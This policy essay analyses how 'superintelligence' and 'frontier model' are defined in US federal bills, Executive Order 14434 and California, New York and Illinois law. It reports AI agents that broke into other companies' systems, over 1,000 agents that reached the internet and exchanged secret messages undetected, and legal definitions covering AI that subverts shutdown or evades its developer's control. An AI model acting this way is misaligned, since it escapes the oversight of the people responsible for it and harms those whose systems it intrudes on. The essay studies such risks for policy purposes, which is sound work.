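The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book made the term popular, used "superintelligence" for an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every field. Many people now treat it as the last of three stages, after narrow AI and AGI, as the North Dakota Legislative Council (2026) does in a memo for state lawmakers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) explains that the word usually refers to theoretical AI more capable than AGI, which would only equal human reasoning. In this ordinary sense, superintelligence is a capability above the human level.

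Companies use the word more loosely. In 2025 Meta put its AI research into a division called Meta Superintelligence Labs, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promised "personal superintelligence", an assistant that would help each user pursue their own goals. Microsoft formed a superintelligence team later that year. Its head, Mustafa Suleyman, said the aim was "humanist superintelligence", meaning advanced AI that serves people, stays within set limits and often specialises in one field, such as medicine. A program that diagnosed diseases better than any doctor could be a "medical superintelligence" in Microsoft's sense, but it would not meet Bostrom's definition if it could do nothing else.

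The petition's description of superintelligence is closer to Bostrom's. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, published the Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. The statement's introductory paragraph describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and controllably. Tens of thousands of people signed the statement, including the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and the political strategist Steve Bannon.

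The petition sets a very high threshold for superintelligence. "All humans" means that a system has to beat the best person at each task, and "essentially all" allows few exceptions. The petition also separates what its signatories want to prohibit from why they want to prohibit it. A system qualifies based on its abilities, while safety and public support determine how long the prohibition lasts. Two people could therefore agree that a system is superintelligent but disagree about whether it is dangerous.

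### Three conditions joined by "and"

The earliest of the four texts is the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), or S. 2938, which Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced on 29 September 2025. It defines artificial superintelligence as AI that has, or that someone could easily modify to have, all of these characteristics:

1. It can enable software or a device to work autonomously and effectively "for long stretches of time in open-ended environments", in pursuit of broad objectives.
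2. It can enable software or a device to "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains or tasks".
3. It can enable software or a device to potentially modify or enhance itself in ways that could plausibly escape human control, "posing substantial and unprecedented risks to humanity".

The definition in S. 2938 is wider than the ordinary definition of superintelligence because "match or exceed" includes human-level AI, which most people would call AGI. It is also narrower in one respect, since it requires more than intellect. Bostrom would call a system superintelligent if it could answer any scientific question better than any scientist, even if it answered only when asked and had no means of changing itself. Under S. 2938, that system would not qualify unless someone could easily give it the missing characteristics.

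The words "easily be modified" are meant to stop a developer from escaping the definition by leaving out one part, but they don't specify who would do the modifying. If a company has published its model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained network), a hobbyist might need only a weekend to add tools for long autonomous work, whereas only the company's staff could make some of the same changes if the weights were secret. Whether a model meets the definition may therefore depend on how the company releases it as well as on what it can do.

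The closing words about risks to humanity are also ambiguous. They could be a further requirement. An evaluator would then have to judge how likely an outcome is, and a developer could argue that good containment made the risk small. Or they could be the drafters' explanation of why self-modification matters. That argument would then be irrelevant, because Congress would already have decided that any AI with this characteristic poses such risks. The rest of the sentence makes the condition easy to meet either way, because "potentially" and "could plausibly" mean that a system needs only a possible capacity that might defeat human control.

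This loose definition would do little damage in S. 2938, because no company's duties depend on it. The bill would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy. Among other tasks, the programme would help Congress judge whether AI could reach superintelligence and draw up options for preventing or managing it, including nationalisation. Developers that had trained a system with more than 10^26 operations would have to take part or face fines of at least $1 million a day. A dispute over whether a system was superintelligent would therefore lead to a disagreement in a report to Congress, with no criminal penalties.

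### Two conditions joined by "or"

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. It is S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House, and both versions were still in committee after the November elections, according to Landes in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported a similar bill in Britain.

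The sponsors changed their description of the ban between announcing it and introducing it. On 3 September they issued a press release, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, and a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. A second release, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted as Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, came out with the bill. The Associated Press, which received the bill before other news organisations, gave its own paraphrase in the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). All four give the conditions as alternatives:

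| Description | AI qualifies if it | or if it |
|---|---|---|
| Press release, 3 September | surpasses human intelligence | could overthrow human governments (the release adds systems with dangerous abilities, such as subverting shutdown commands) |
| One-page summary, 3 September | matches or exceeds people across a broad range of domains or tasks | could plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government |
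| Associated Press, 23 September | exceeds human cognitive ability | could plan and execute the destruction or disempowerment of humanity |
| Press release, 23 September | exceeds people across most domains | could destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government |

The most important change is the removal of the word "match". With it, the summary of 3 September would have banned human-level AI as superintelligence. Axios noted that on the same day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which its president thought could qualify as AGI. If he was right, Astra would probably have met the sponsors' definition of superintelligence. "Most domains" is also harder to meet than "a broad range", since a system could match people in thirty varied fields and still do very badly in most others.

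The early summary closely resembles S. 2938. Both cover AI that "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" certain characteristics, and both refer to systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities". Sanders and Casar's staff probably started from the older bill. If so, they made one of its three conditions sufficient by itself. "Match or exceed" was tolerable in S. 2938 because the bill also required autonomy and self-modification, but nothing else narrowed it in the summary.

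A court would apply the bill's definition, not a press release's, so some of the differences in the table may be shorthand. For example, the second release omits "plan and execute", but the Associated Press includes it, and Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* describes systems that could plan and carry out such actions. Other paraphrases differ more. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* describes systems capable of "threatening or displacing the federal government". "Threatening" is broader than "displacing", because a program that broke into the Treasury's computers could threaten the government without coming close to replacing it.

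The disempowerment condition measures a capability by its outcome. Nobody can test it directly, because a successful test would cause the catastrophe. Evaluators would have to infer the answer from smaller abilities, such as hacking, persuasion and long-range planning, and decide what resources to assume the system has. Case C, the large model with ordinary abilities, could do enormous damage if a government connected it to nuclear missiles, but most of that power would come from the missiles.

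Overthrowing the federal government alone would not disempower humanity, so "including" seems to add a lesser event rather than give an example of disempowerment. A system that could run a successful coup in Washington might then qualify even if it posed little threat to people in Brazil. The earlier word "undermining" was even looser and could have covered a system that was very good at generating political disinformation.

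In remarks excerpted in Grabien's *Dem Rep. Casar*, Casar also described superintelligence in a third way, as AI so powerful that it "goes beyond human capabilities to control it or turn it off". Whether AI fits that description depends partly on the people in charge of it. A brilliant system would not fit if it had a reliable off switch, but a much weaker one might if its owners had let it copy itself across the internet.

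### Precursors to superintelligence

The bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call, these include the ability to give "uplift" (material help) in designing nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions.

Self-modification alone is enough to bring a system under the prohibition in the Sanders–Casar bill, whereas in S. 2938 it is one of three characteristics that a system must have to count as a superintelligence, and the result is a government study.

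"Precursor" suggests a stage on the way to superintelligence. The word fits self-modification, since a system that could improve itself might eventually exceed people at everything, but it doesn't fit weapons uplift well. The developer of case B, the specialised biology model, could improve it for decades without turning it into a general intellect. Lawmakers still have good reason to worry about case B, because it could help someone cause an epidemic.

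Reports differ on whether this part of the bill concerns a capability or its use. The sponsors' second release refers to halting dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to develop biochemical weapons. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* instead mentions a ban on using AI to design nuclear and biological weapons. A ban on use would not affect case B's developer until a customer misused the model, while a ban on the capability would apply as soon as the model had it, even if every customer was a vaccine researcher.

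### The order that renamed artificial intelligence

Six days after Sanders and Casar introduced their bill, President Trump signed an order that gave "superintelligence" a far wider meaning. It requires federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in letters, websites, reports and other documents that are not statutes. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* prints the full text. Section 3 defines the new term as "the technologies and systems encompassed by the term 'artificial intelligence'" in an existing federal statute.

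That statute covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people. S. 2938, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, uses almost the same wording to define "artificial intelligence". The order therefore uses "Super Intelligence" for what the bill calls AI, and the bill's "artificial superintelligence" is a small and possibly empty part of that category. The order's term covers a program that recommends films. It also covers America.gov, a new government website that uses Google's and xAI's models to answer questions about federal services. The White House had already used the new term to describe the site, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*.

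The order gives a different impression in its opening section, which praises today's frontier systems and argues that they represent "not merely artificial intelligence, but a new era of Super Intelligence". There the term refers to a capability that only the best systems have, but two sections later it refers to a type of system that includes even the least capable. The order states this definition openly, so this is not strictly equivocation, but the reasons it gives for the new name apply to only a few of the systems that now bear it.

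Trump's own reason was that the word "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake". Hindustan Times reports that another aim was to improve the public's increasingly negative view of AI. On 8 October Trump posted that the White House considers anyone who still uses the old term "THE ENEMY", according to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). The order, number 14434, changes no statute, places no duties on private parties and contains no penalties.

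The order could lead to a statutory definition. Section 3 gave the President's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November 2026, to propose a definition for Congress to enact, one that "reflects the capabilities described in section 1". The adviser also had to assess whether it should replace the current statutory definition of AI. On 2 November, Arnold & Porter was still waiting for the proposal and noted that the order does not say whether the public will see it. The President could have received a draft without publishing it, and a draft would have no legal force until Congress passed it.

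A definition that followed section 1 closely would be hard to apply. That section refers to systems that "amplify human ingenuity" and let Americans achieve things that were previously impossible. These are effects on people, and case A might produce them for an engineer but not for a retired judge. If Congress put a narrow definition of this kind into existing statutes, laws that now cover all AI might no longer cover ordinary systems, such as software that screens job applicants.

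### The three cases under the four texts

The table applies the definitions to the three invented systems. The Sanders–Casar bill has two columns because the change from "match" to "exceed" affects the result.

| System | Statement on Superintelligence | S. 2938 | Ban bill, 3 September summary | Ban bill, 23 September release | Executive Order 14434 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A: matches professionals at most computer-based work | No | Only if it can also work alone for long periods and potentially modify itself to escape control | Yes | Depends on which humans it must exceed | Yes |
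| Case B: biology model that could help cause an epidemic | No | No | Probably not | Probably not superintelligence, but banned as a precursor | Yes |
| Case C: large model, ordinary for its year | No | Only if ordinary models meet all three conditions by then | Depends on the year | Only if ordinary models exceed people in most domains by then | Yes |

Case A shows that removing "match" did not settle whether human-level AI is banned. The model equals an accountant at accounting, a programmer at programming and a translator at translation. It does not exceed the performance of those professionals, but it exceeds that of an average person, who can do none of those jobs well, in many fields. The petition avoids this problem with the words "all humans". Neither the sponsors' descriptions nor S. 2938 specifies a comparison group.

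The phrase "plan and execute" seems to exclude case B, because a person would have to form the plan, make the pathogen and release it. A terrible epidemic might also fall well short of destroying or disempowering humanity. *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a commentary on the bill by the technology blogger Ganglani (2026), argues instead that a narrow model able to design a pathogen would arguably count as superintelligence. However, he paraphrases the condition as being capable of extinction or "catastrophic destruction", which is broader than the sponsors' wording. His practical conclusion may still be right, since the bill would ban case B as a precursor.

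Case C's abilities are ordinary for its year, so it would meet the summary's definition in a year when ordinary models match people across a broad range of tasks, even if nobody altered the model. The bill's temporary pause on advanced AI would affect case C much sooner. According to Landes, the pause covers systems trained with more than 10^25 operations. That includes cases A and C but not case B.

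### Why "and" and "or" matter so much

Suppose companies build 100 advanced systems over the next few years. Of these, 30 match or exceed people in most fields, 20 can work alone for long periods, and 10 can modify themselves in ways that might escape control. A definition that requires all three characteristics covers at most 10 systems and possibly none. A definition that requires at least one covers between 30 and 60. Adding another characteristic to the list can only narrow the first definition and broaden the second.

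The choice also determines how easily people get a clear answer. Under S. 2938, a lawyer who can show that a system plainly lacks one characteristic can ignore the other two, however vague they are. Case B fails on general cognition, so nobody has to decide what "potentially" means. Under the Sanders–Casar definition, the same lawyer has to rule out both conditions. Showing that case B isn't generally smarter than people is easy, but showing that it lacks "sufficient capabilities" to disempower humanity takes more work because that phrase has no agreed test.

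To prove that a system falls under a definition that joins its conditions with "and", a regulator needs good evidence for every condition, while the developer needs to rebut only one. A company could build a highly autonomous system that outperformed the company's scientists, keep the self-improvement software in a separate program, and argue that it had no superintelligence. The "easily be modified" clause covers this case only if connecting the two programs counts as easy.

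Neither "and" nor "or" is better in general. Conditions joined by "and" can each be fairly loose because the others narrow the class, but when they are joined by "or", each must justify the consequences alone. If S. 2938 used "or", an unremarkable AI agent that could run a warehouse for a month might count as a superintelligence. If the Sanders–Casar definition used "and", the ban would cover only systems that both exceeded people in most fields and could destroy or disempower humanity. The government would then have to prove that a system was this dangerous before it could stop the developer, and by the time it had enough evidence, it might be too late to act.

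### How wide a ban should be

That last difficulty is the best reason for a wide ban, and the sponsors' examples show why they did not want to rely on general intelligence alone. In their first release, they cite AI systems at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that had broken into other companies' systems. They also describe more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI that got onto the internet on their own and exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages, which the company took nearly two weeks to discover. Researchers had also used AI to create new viruses. None of this required a system that exceeded people in most domains, so a ban limited to superintelligence in the ordinary sense might not have prevented any of it.

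The examples support rules on particular dangerous abilities more strongly than they support a ban on human-level or superhuman intellect. Supporters of the ban rely on a prediction. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking only for himself, told the Associated Press that the most likely result of the current path is "an existential catastrophe for humanity". Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, thought superintelligence could go "either extremely right or extremely wrong" and that nobody should be playing such games. Someone who shares that view will accept a ban that catches some harmless systems, because missing a dangerous one would be so much worse.

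Ganglani accepts that a safety campaigner would see the "or" as an advantage, but he objects that a company's lawyer could not tell its engineers what they may legally train. The precursor rules worry him even more, because self-improvement comes in degrees. Engineers have for years used software that automatically searches for good training settings, which is a weak form of self-improvement. If "modify its own functions" covered such software, the bill would ban ordinary research, but if it covered only fully independent self-improvement, developers might reach it before a regulator noticed.

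The penalties make this uncertainty more serious. Individuals face up to 20 years in prison, and companies face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". Tom's Guide reports that the prison sentences apply to certain company decision-makers, and to people outside companies, who violate the law recklessly. The recklessness requirement gives some protection to an engineer who made an honest mistake. But recklessness usually means ignoring a known risk, and a company with a division named after superintelligence would find it hard to argue that it never considered the possibility of building it. American courts can also strike down a criminal law that is too vague to give people fair notice of what it forbids.

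Sanders and Casar compare their penalties with those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The comparison is a reasonable way to show how dangerous they think the technology is, but it is less helpful as a guide to enforcement. Inspectors can measure uranium enrichment but have no comparable instrument for measuring whether a model could disempower humanity.

Some opponents accept the sponsors' fears but dislike the remedy. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the campaign group Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". Others, including some people in the technology industry, told Casar that America should not pause without an international agreement. Better definitions would not satisfy these opponents, because they disagree about strategy. Casar has tried to reassure people worried about the bill's breadth,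 saying that it would not pause all AI systems and that he looks forward to medical breakthroughs from AI. The precursor rules determine whether that reassurance holds for a specialised model like case B, which might help discover a vaccine as well as a weapon.

### Speeches, polls and treaties after the renaming

The new federal meaning caused confusion even before Trump signed the order. On 22 September he told the UN General Assembly that "we will only encourage superintelligence", and announced in the same speech that American documents would use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The next day Casar warned that superintelligence could kill countless people and added, "But Donald Trump says he wants to encourage it." Common Dreams wrote that Trump was apparently unaware that the word had a specific meaning in AI. Given his announcement, Trump most likely meant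 that he would encourage AI.

Casar and Trump do disagree about policy, since Trump also said he would not "rein it in", but the quotation doesn't show that the President wants machines beyond human control. A careful reader might notice that the order uses two capitalised words and the bill uses one, but people listening to a speech can't hear that difference.

The order would also make opinion polls easy to misread. Hindustan Times cites a Quinnipiac University poll in which 71 percent of respondents preferred stricter guardrails on AI. A federal agency that followed the order would have to report this as support for stricter guardrails on Super Intelligence. Many readers would conclude that the public fears a future superhuman machine, when respondents may have been thinking of the chatbots already on their phones.

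A poll that used the word "superintelligence" in its question would be even harder to interpret. Suppose that 60 percent of people would ban AI that outperforms everyone at nearly everything, and 15 percent would ban all AI. If every respondent understands "superintelligence" in the first sense, 60 percent will support a ban. If a third of them have picked up the government's meaning, which covers all AI, 45 percent will (two-thirds of 60, plus one-third of 15). Support would appear to have fallen although nobody had changed their mind. A pollster could detect this by giving a definition to half of the respondents and comparing the two groups.

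Companies now have to use both "AI" and "SI". Arnold & Porter advises them to choose their terms carefully in proposals and filings to agencies, which may refuse to acknowledge "AI", but to keep "AI" when they cite existing statutes and contracts. A contractor might therefore describe a customer-service chatbot as "SI" in a bid to one agency. If the Sanders–Casar ban became law, the contractor would not admit to violating it by using that term, because the ban would have its own definition. But an investor or foreign journalist who read the bid could easily think the chatbot was banned.

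A misreading could do the most harm in international agreements. On the day he signed the order, Trump also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of six technology companies. The accord provides for voluntary controls and audits of frontier models, covering risks such as cybersecurity and biological threats, though its title suggests a pact about machines that surpass humanity. The Sanders–Casar bill would direct American diplomats to seek a worldwide ban on superintelligence. If they proposed the ban in the government's current vocabulary, a foreign ministry could take it as a request to give up AI altogether. Chinese has separate terms for "artificial intelligence" and "superintelligence", so a translator in Beijing would have to decide which one the American government meant.

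## Frontier models in American state and federal law

The ban on superintelligence is still a bill, but "frontier model" is already a legal class in California, New York and Illinois. In all three states it helps determine which companies must publish safety plans and report serious accidents, and the threshold is 10^26 training operations. In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year were below that threshold, including some that had advanced the frontier of capability. Legislators explained these laws as covering the most advanced models but defined "frontier" by training compute, so the laws leave out some of the models they were meant for.

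### From the leading models to a fixed number

"Frontier" started as a relative term. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes frontier models as the most capable foundation models. Its examples from March 2025 include xAI's Grok-3, DeepSeek's R1, Google's Gemini 2.0 and Meta's Llama 3.3. Under this definition, a model stops being a frontier model once enough more capable ones appear, even if it hasn't changed.

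The fixed number came from a federal order, Executive Order 14110, which set a threshold of 10^26 operations in 2023. Maldonado points out that no model on the market had reached it at the time. California's first attempt at a frontier law, SB 1047, set a threshold of $100 million in training costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 and asked a group of academics for the advice that became the California report.

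The compute threshold and the comparative definition covered different models from the beginning. According to Maldonado, Grok 3 was the first model to pass 10^26 operations, in February 2025. R1, Gemini 2.0 and Llama 3.3, which came out earlier, were described as frontier models in the California report but were below the threshold that California adopted later in 2025.

Bommasani and colleagues received more than 60 responses to a draft of the report, mostly from universities, companies and non-profit groups. Some respondents were confused by the terms "frontier AI", "foundation models" and "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), while others liked having separate terms. The published summary doesn't give the size of either group, so it can't show how common the confusion was. The confusion is understandable because the report's categories can overlap. A foundation model is a type of system,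 a frontier model is one of the best systems of that type, and AGI is a possible future AI that equals people at almost all mental tasks. One product could easily be both a foundation model and a frontier model, and some company executives think theirs is already AGI.

California's SB 53 uses "frontier" in both a moving and a fixed sense. In the findings, as copied in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the legislature is concerned about "the very most advanced artificial intelligence systems" and wants to spare smaller companies "behind the frontier". This frontier moves as the most advanced systems improve. A few paragraphs later, the act defines a frontier model by a threshold of 10^26 operations, which stays the same until the legislature changes it.

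### The definitions in the three state laws

SB 53 builds its main terms on top of one another:

| Term | Definition | What it refers to | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation model | Has broad training data, a design for general output, and adaptability to many distinctive tasks | A system type | All the other terms |
| Frontier model | A foundation model above 10^26 training operations | A system type, marked off by a proxy | Transparency reports and incident reports |
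| Large frontier developer | A developer of a frontier model whose revenue, including affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year | A company, marked off by a proxy | A published safety framework, and fines |
| Capability thresholds | Whatever each large developer chooses | A capability | The developer's assessments and safeguards |
| Catastrophic risk | A risk of mass casualties or billion-dollar damage | An outcome | What the safety framework has to address |

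The act applies the system type first, so its capability test never applies to a model below the compute line. For a model above the line, a large developer chooses the thresholds it uses to decide whether the model "has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk", and must describe them. Two companies with equally dangerous models could choose different thresholds and both comply.

An earlier version of the bill defined "dangerous capabilities" separately. A California State Assembly committee analysis lists, among the amendments, "collapsing" that definition into "catastrophic risk". The definition of what a model can do thus became part of the definition of possible harm to the public.

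The remaining definition has two parts. One is the size of the harm: death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The other is the model's role. During the incident, the model must do at least one of these things:

1. Give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
2. Carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight.
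3. Evade the control of its developer or user.

These conditions make the definition narrower than its name suggests. If a hospital's frontier model miscalculated drug doses and killed 60 patients in one night, the deaths would exceed the threshold, but an unintentional error probably wouldn't count as any of the three listed acts. Two separate attacks that each killed 30 people would also fall outside the definition, because the threshold applies to each incident separately.

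In the main part of the act, whether a danger counts as a catastrophic risk also depends on the type of system, because the risk has to come from a frontier model. If a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations helped a terrorist kill 10,000 people, it would not fit the statutory definition. The act's whistleblower rules define the term more broadly, replacing "frontier model" with "foundation model". A safety employee at a frontier developer could therefore be legally protected for reporting a danger from one of the company's smaller models, even though the company has no duty to report an incident involving that model.

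New York's RAISE Act originally defined frontier models differently. It used a similar compute threshold but narrowed the definition with a minimum of $100 million in computing costs and widened it to include models that developers had distilled from larger ones. Amendments in March 2026 removed both provisions and adopted California's language, according to Maldonado. New York's act takes effect in January 2027, and its main duties also apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

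Illinois's SB 315 uses the same model definition. Maldonado summarises catastrophic risk in these statutes as mass casualties or billion-dollar damage, so all three combine a system type with an outcome in much the same way. The laws address capabilities mainly through developers' safety frameworks. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) identifies these frameworks, transparency and incident reporting as what the three laws have in common.

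### The invented systems under the compute line

Only case C of the three invented systems is a frontier model under these laws, although its abilities are ordinary. In California, its developer would have to publish a basic report when releasing it, including the model's languages, intended uses and restrictions. If the developer's revenue exceeded $500 million, it would also need a safety framework and could face fines of up to $1 million per violation. A smaller developer would still have to report critical safety incidents, but the act's fines apply only to large developers.

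Case A matches professionals at most computer-based work, but it used 4×10^25 operations and is not a frontier model. If its developer has also trained a larger model that is one, the company is a frontier developer but still needs no transparency report for case A.

Case B, the biology model, falls outside the definition for two reasons. Its 10^24 operations are a hundredth of the threshold, and it isn't a foundation model, because its developer did not design it for general output. California's legislators acknowledged in one finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may become dangerous and need further legislation. But that finding also concerns only foundation models, so a law that followed it closely would still not cover case B.

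Changing the compute threshold wouldn't sort these cases correctly either. To include case A, the threshold would have to be below 4×10^25 operations. Case C used 2×10^26, so any such threshold would include it too. No minimum level of compute can cover a capable model and exclude a weaker one that took more operations to train. To cover case B by compute alone, a legislature would have to set the threshold below 10^24 and also drop the requirement of generality.

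### How the law counts operations

Anthropic's disclosure, which Kaplan published on 4 December 2026, shows that case A resembles real models. Many of the Claude models were considerably below 10^26 operations. Whether this puts them outside SB 53 depends on which operations each side counts.

SB 53 counts both the original training run and later stages, including any material modification that the developer makes to an earlier foundation model. If Kaplan's figure had covered only the first stage, some of the models might have passed the threshold later. But *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish has confirmed that the figure includes the later stages (backslashN, 2026). Most of the year's Claude models therefore appear to fall outside California's definition, even with later training counted.

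Anthropic can still be a frontier developer, since training one model above the threshold is enough. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on the same post, thinks training Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models probably took more than 10^26 operations. The act doesn't require transparency or incident reports for models below the threshold, but it encourages developers to report incidents involving foundation models that aren't frontier models. The public therefore depends on companies to voluntarily disclose more than the law requires.

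Because the count of training operations is cumulative, an update can turn an existing model into a frontier model. Suppose a developer uses 7×10^25 operations to train a model and 2×10^25 on each of two updates, the second of which only improves the model's Portuguese. The total is 9×10^25 after the first update and 1.1×10^26 after the second, which puts the model over the 10^26 threshold.

Distillation could have the opposite effect. If the developer distilled the same model into a smaller one, using 3×10^25 operations to train it, the smaller model might inherit most of the abilities and remain far below the threshold. SB 53 doesn't mention distillation. A regulator could argue that the original model's training should count, but the developer would reply that it had trained a new model, not modified the old one. New York's original wording would have covered this case, so its removal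 is a loss.

SB 53 also counts each operation the same whether a chip uses 8-bit numbers or more precise 16-bit ones. According to Nesov, the latest Nvidia chips run 4.4 times as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, while older chips run about twice as fast. A developer could therefore cross the threshold by switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers and running the same chips for the same time. The model might improve, but nothing suggests that it would become 4.4 times as capable.

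### Why lawmakers use compute

Despite these problems, compute has the advantage that developers know it earlier than they know better measures of danger. Bommasani and colleagues compare thresholds based on a company's size, a model's cost, its test results and its effects on the public. In general, the closer a measure is to the harm, the later it becomes available. Nobody can count a model's users, for example, until after its release. The delay matters if a law is meant to govern training. If the law applies only to models that show dangerous capabilities in tests after training, a developer finds out too late to follow a rule about choosing training data.

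Compute is also relatively easy to measure. Developers can calculate it with established methods, and data centre operators may be able to confirm their figures. With a capability threshold, regulators and companies would first have to agree on the tests, and a company could dispute whether the testers had used the right prompts. Bommasani and colleagues warn that when companies alone decide whether a law covers them, they may all decide that it doesn't, as happened with an earlier AI rule in New York. A compute threshold reduces that risk if others can verify the figure.

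People outside the companies have so far been unable to verify how much compute was used to train a model. Nesov had estimated that Anthropic's Opus 4 models took about 3×10^26 operations, and lowered the estimate after Kaplan's article. On 30 November David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, put leading frontier models at roughly 10^27, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. Four days later, Anthropic revealed that most of its new models were at less than a tenth of that. Laboratories usually keep training compute secret for competitive reasons, and SB 53 doesn't require transparency reports to include it. An inspector with access to the records can easily check the figure, but a journalist who suspects that a model is just above the threshold has little evidence.

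Bommasani and colleagues also list reasons to doubt compute as a measure of danger. Different kinds of model, such as text and image models, need very different amounts. Better methods reduce the compute needed for a given ability, and training compute does not measure how many people use a model or what they use it for. Some newer models also do much of their computing after training, when they work through each question. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi quotes a researcher at the evaluation group METR, writing in a personal capacity, who preferred pretraining loss to compute alone because much of AI's contribution to AI research seems to consist of making training more efficient.

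They conclude that compute works best as a first filter, which identifies models for closer examination at low cost. It can flag some harmless models, because later tests will clear them, but it should rarely miss a dangerous one, because nobody will examine that model again. By this standard, the 10^26 threshold is now too high. Including case C means some paperwork or a round of testing for its developer, but if case A is excluded, no official has to look at it.

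### Moving the line to 10^25

Anthropic has come to a similar view. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, McCandlish said the company had called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53, and that it has recommended 10^25 for large developers since June 2026. He expected the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because he believes Anthropic trains models more efficiently. He also blamed reliance on the 10^26 threshold for leaving the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. In that incident, in summer 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into another technology company's systems.

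Sacks objects that a threshold of 10^25 would raise costs for smaller developers and so help their richer competitors. In October he made a similar complaint about a draft federal bill by Anthropic that used this threshold. His post, which 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces, warned that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". The threshold would cover more models over time because companies keep training larger ones. Maldonado cites Epoch AI's projection that about 30 notable models will have passed even the higher threshold by 2027.

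Anthropic's figures weaken part of this objection. Most of the new Claude models, some of which were leading models, are less than ten times above 10^25, whereas Sacks put the leading models a hundred times above it. The concern about small companies is stronger, though a revenue requirement could exempt them, and McCandlish's recommendation is about large developers. Bommasani and colleagues, however, advise against general thresholds based on company size, and they give DeepSeek as evidence that a small organisation can build an influential and potentially risky model.

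A lower threshold would also go out of date. If developers needed only a third as many operations each year as the year before to produce the same ability, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 3×10^25 next year and about 10^25 the year after. Cutting the threshold to a tenth would then delay the problem by about two years.

By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definition of "frontier model" so that it applies to models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". If officials take that phrase to mean the few newest and best models, they have a reason to raise the threshold as the number of large models grows. If they also want to include efficient models like case A, they have a reason to lower it, and a single threshold can't meet both aims.

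The act also directs the department to prefer definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before training and that outsiders can verify. These are the usual arguments for compute, so the criteria favour keeping it as a proxy even though the review's stated aim suggests measuring capability. A reasonable compromise would be to use a low compute threshold to decide which models to test, and to base the heavier duties on the results. This would still miss case B, which needs a separate rule for biological models. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) argue that how California carries out the act will matter elsewhere in the country and abroad. New York and Illinois have already copied California's definition once.

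### The three federal bills

Congress is considering three frontier AI bills that would give the government much stronger powers than the state laws do. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), each would create a regulator in the Department of Commerce, set up a testing regime and let the government block dangerous models. If a definition covers a model it shouldn't, these bills might prevent the company from releasing the model, while the state laws might only require an unnecessary report.

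Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the original FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925; Restrepo, 2026, *The FRONTIER Act Explained*) in July 2026. It grew out of their earlier discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, which used California's compute threshold. The draft assigned its main duties by both type of system and type of company, applying them to companies that had trained a frontier model and had at least $500 million in annual revenue (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*).

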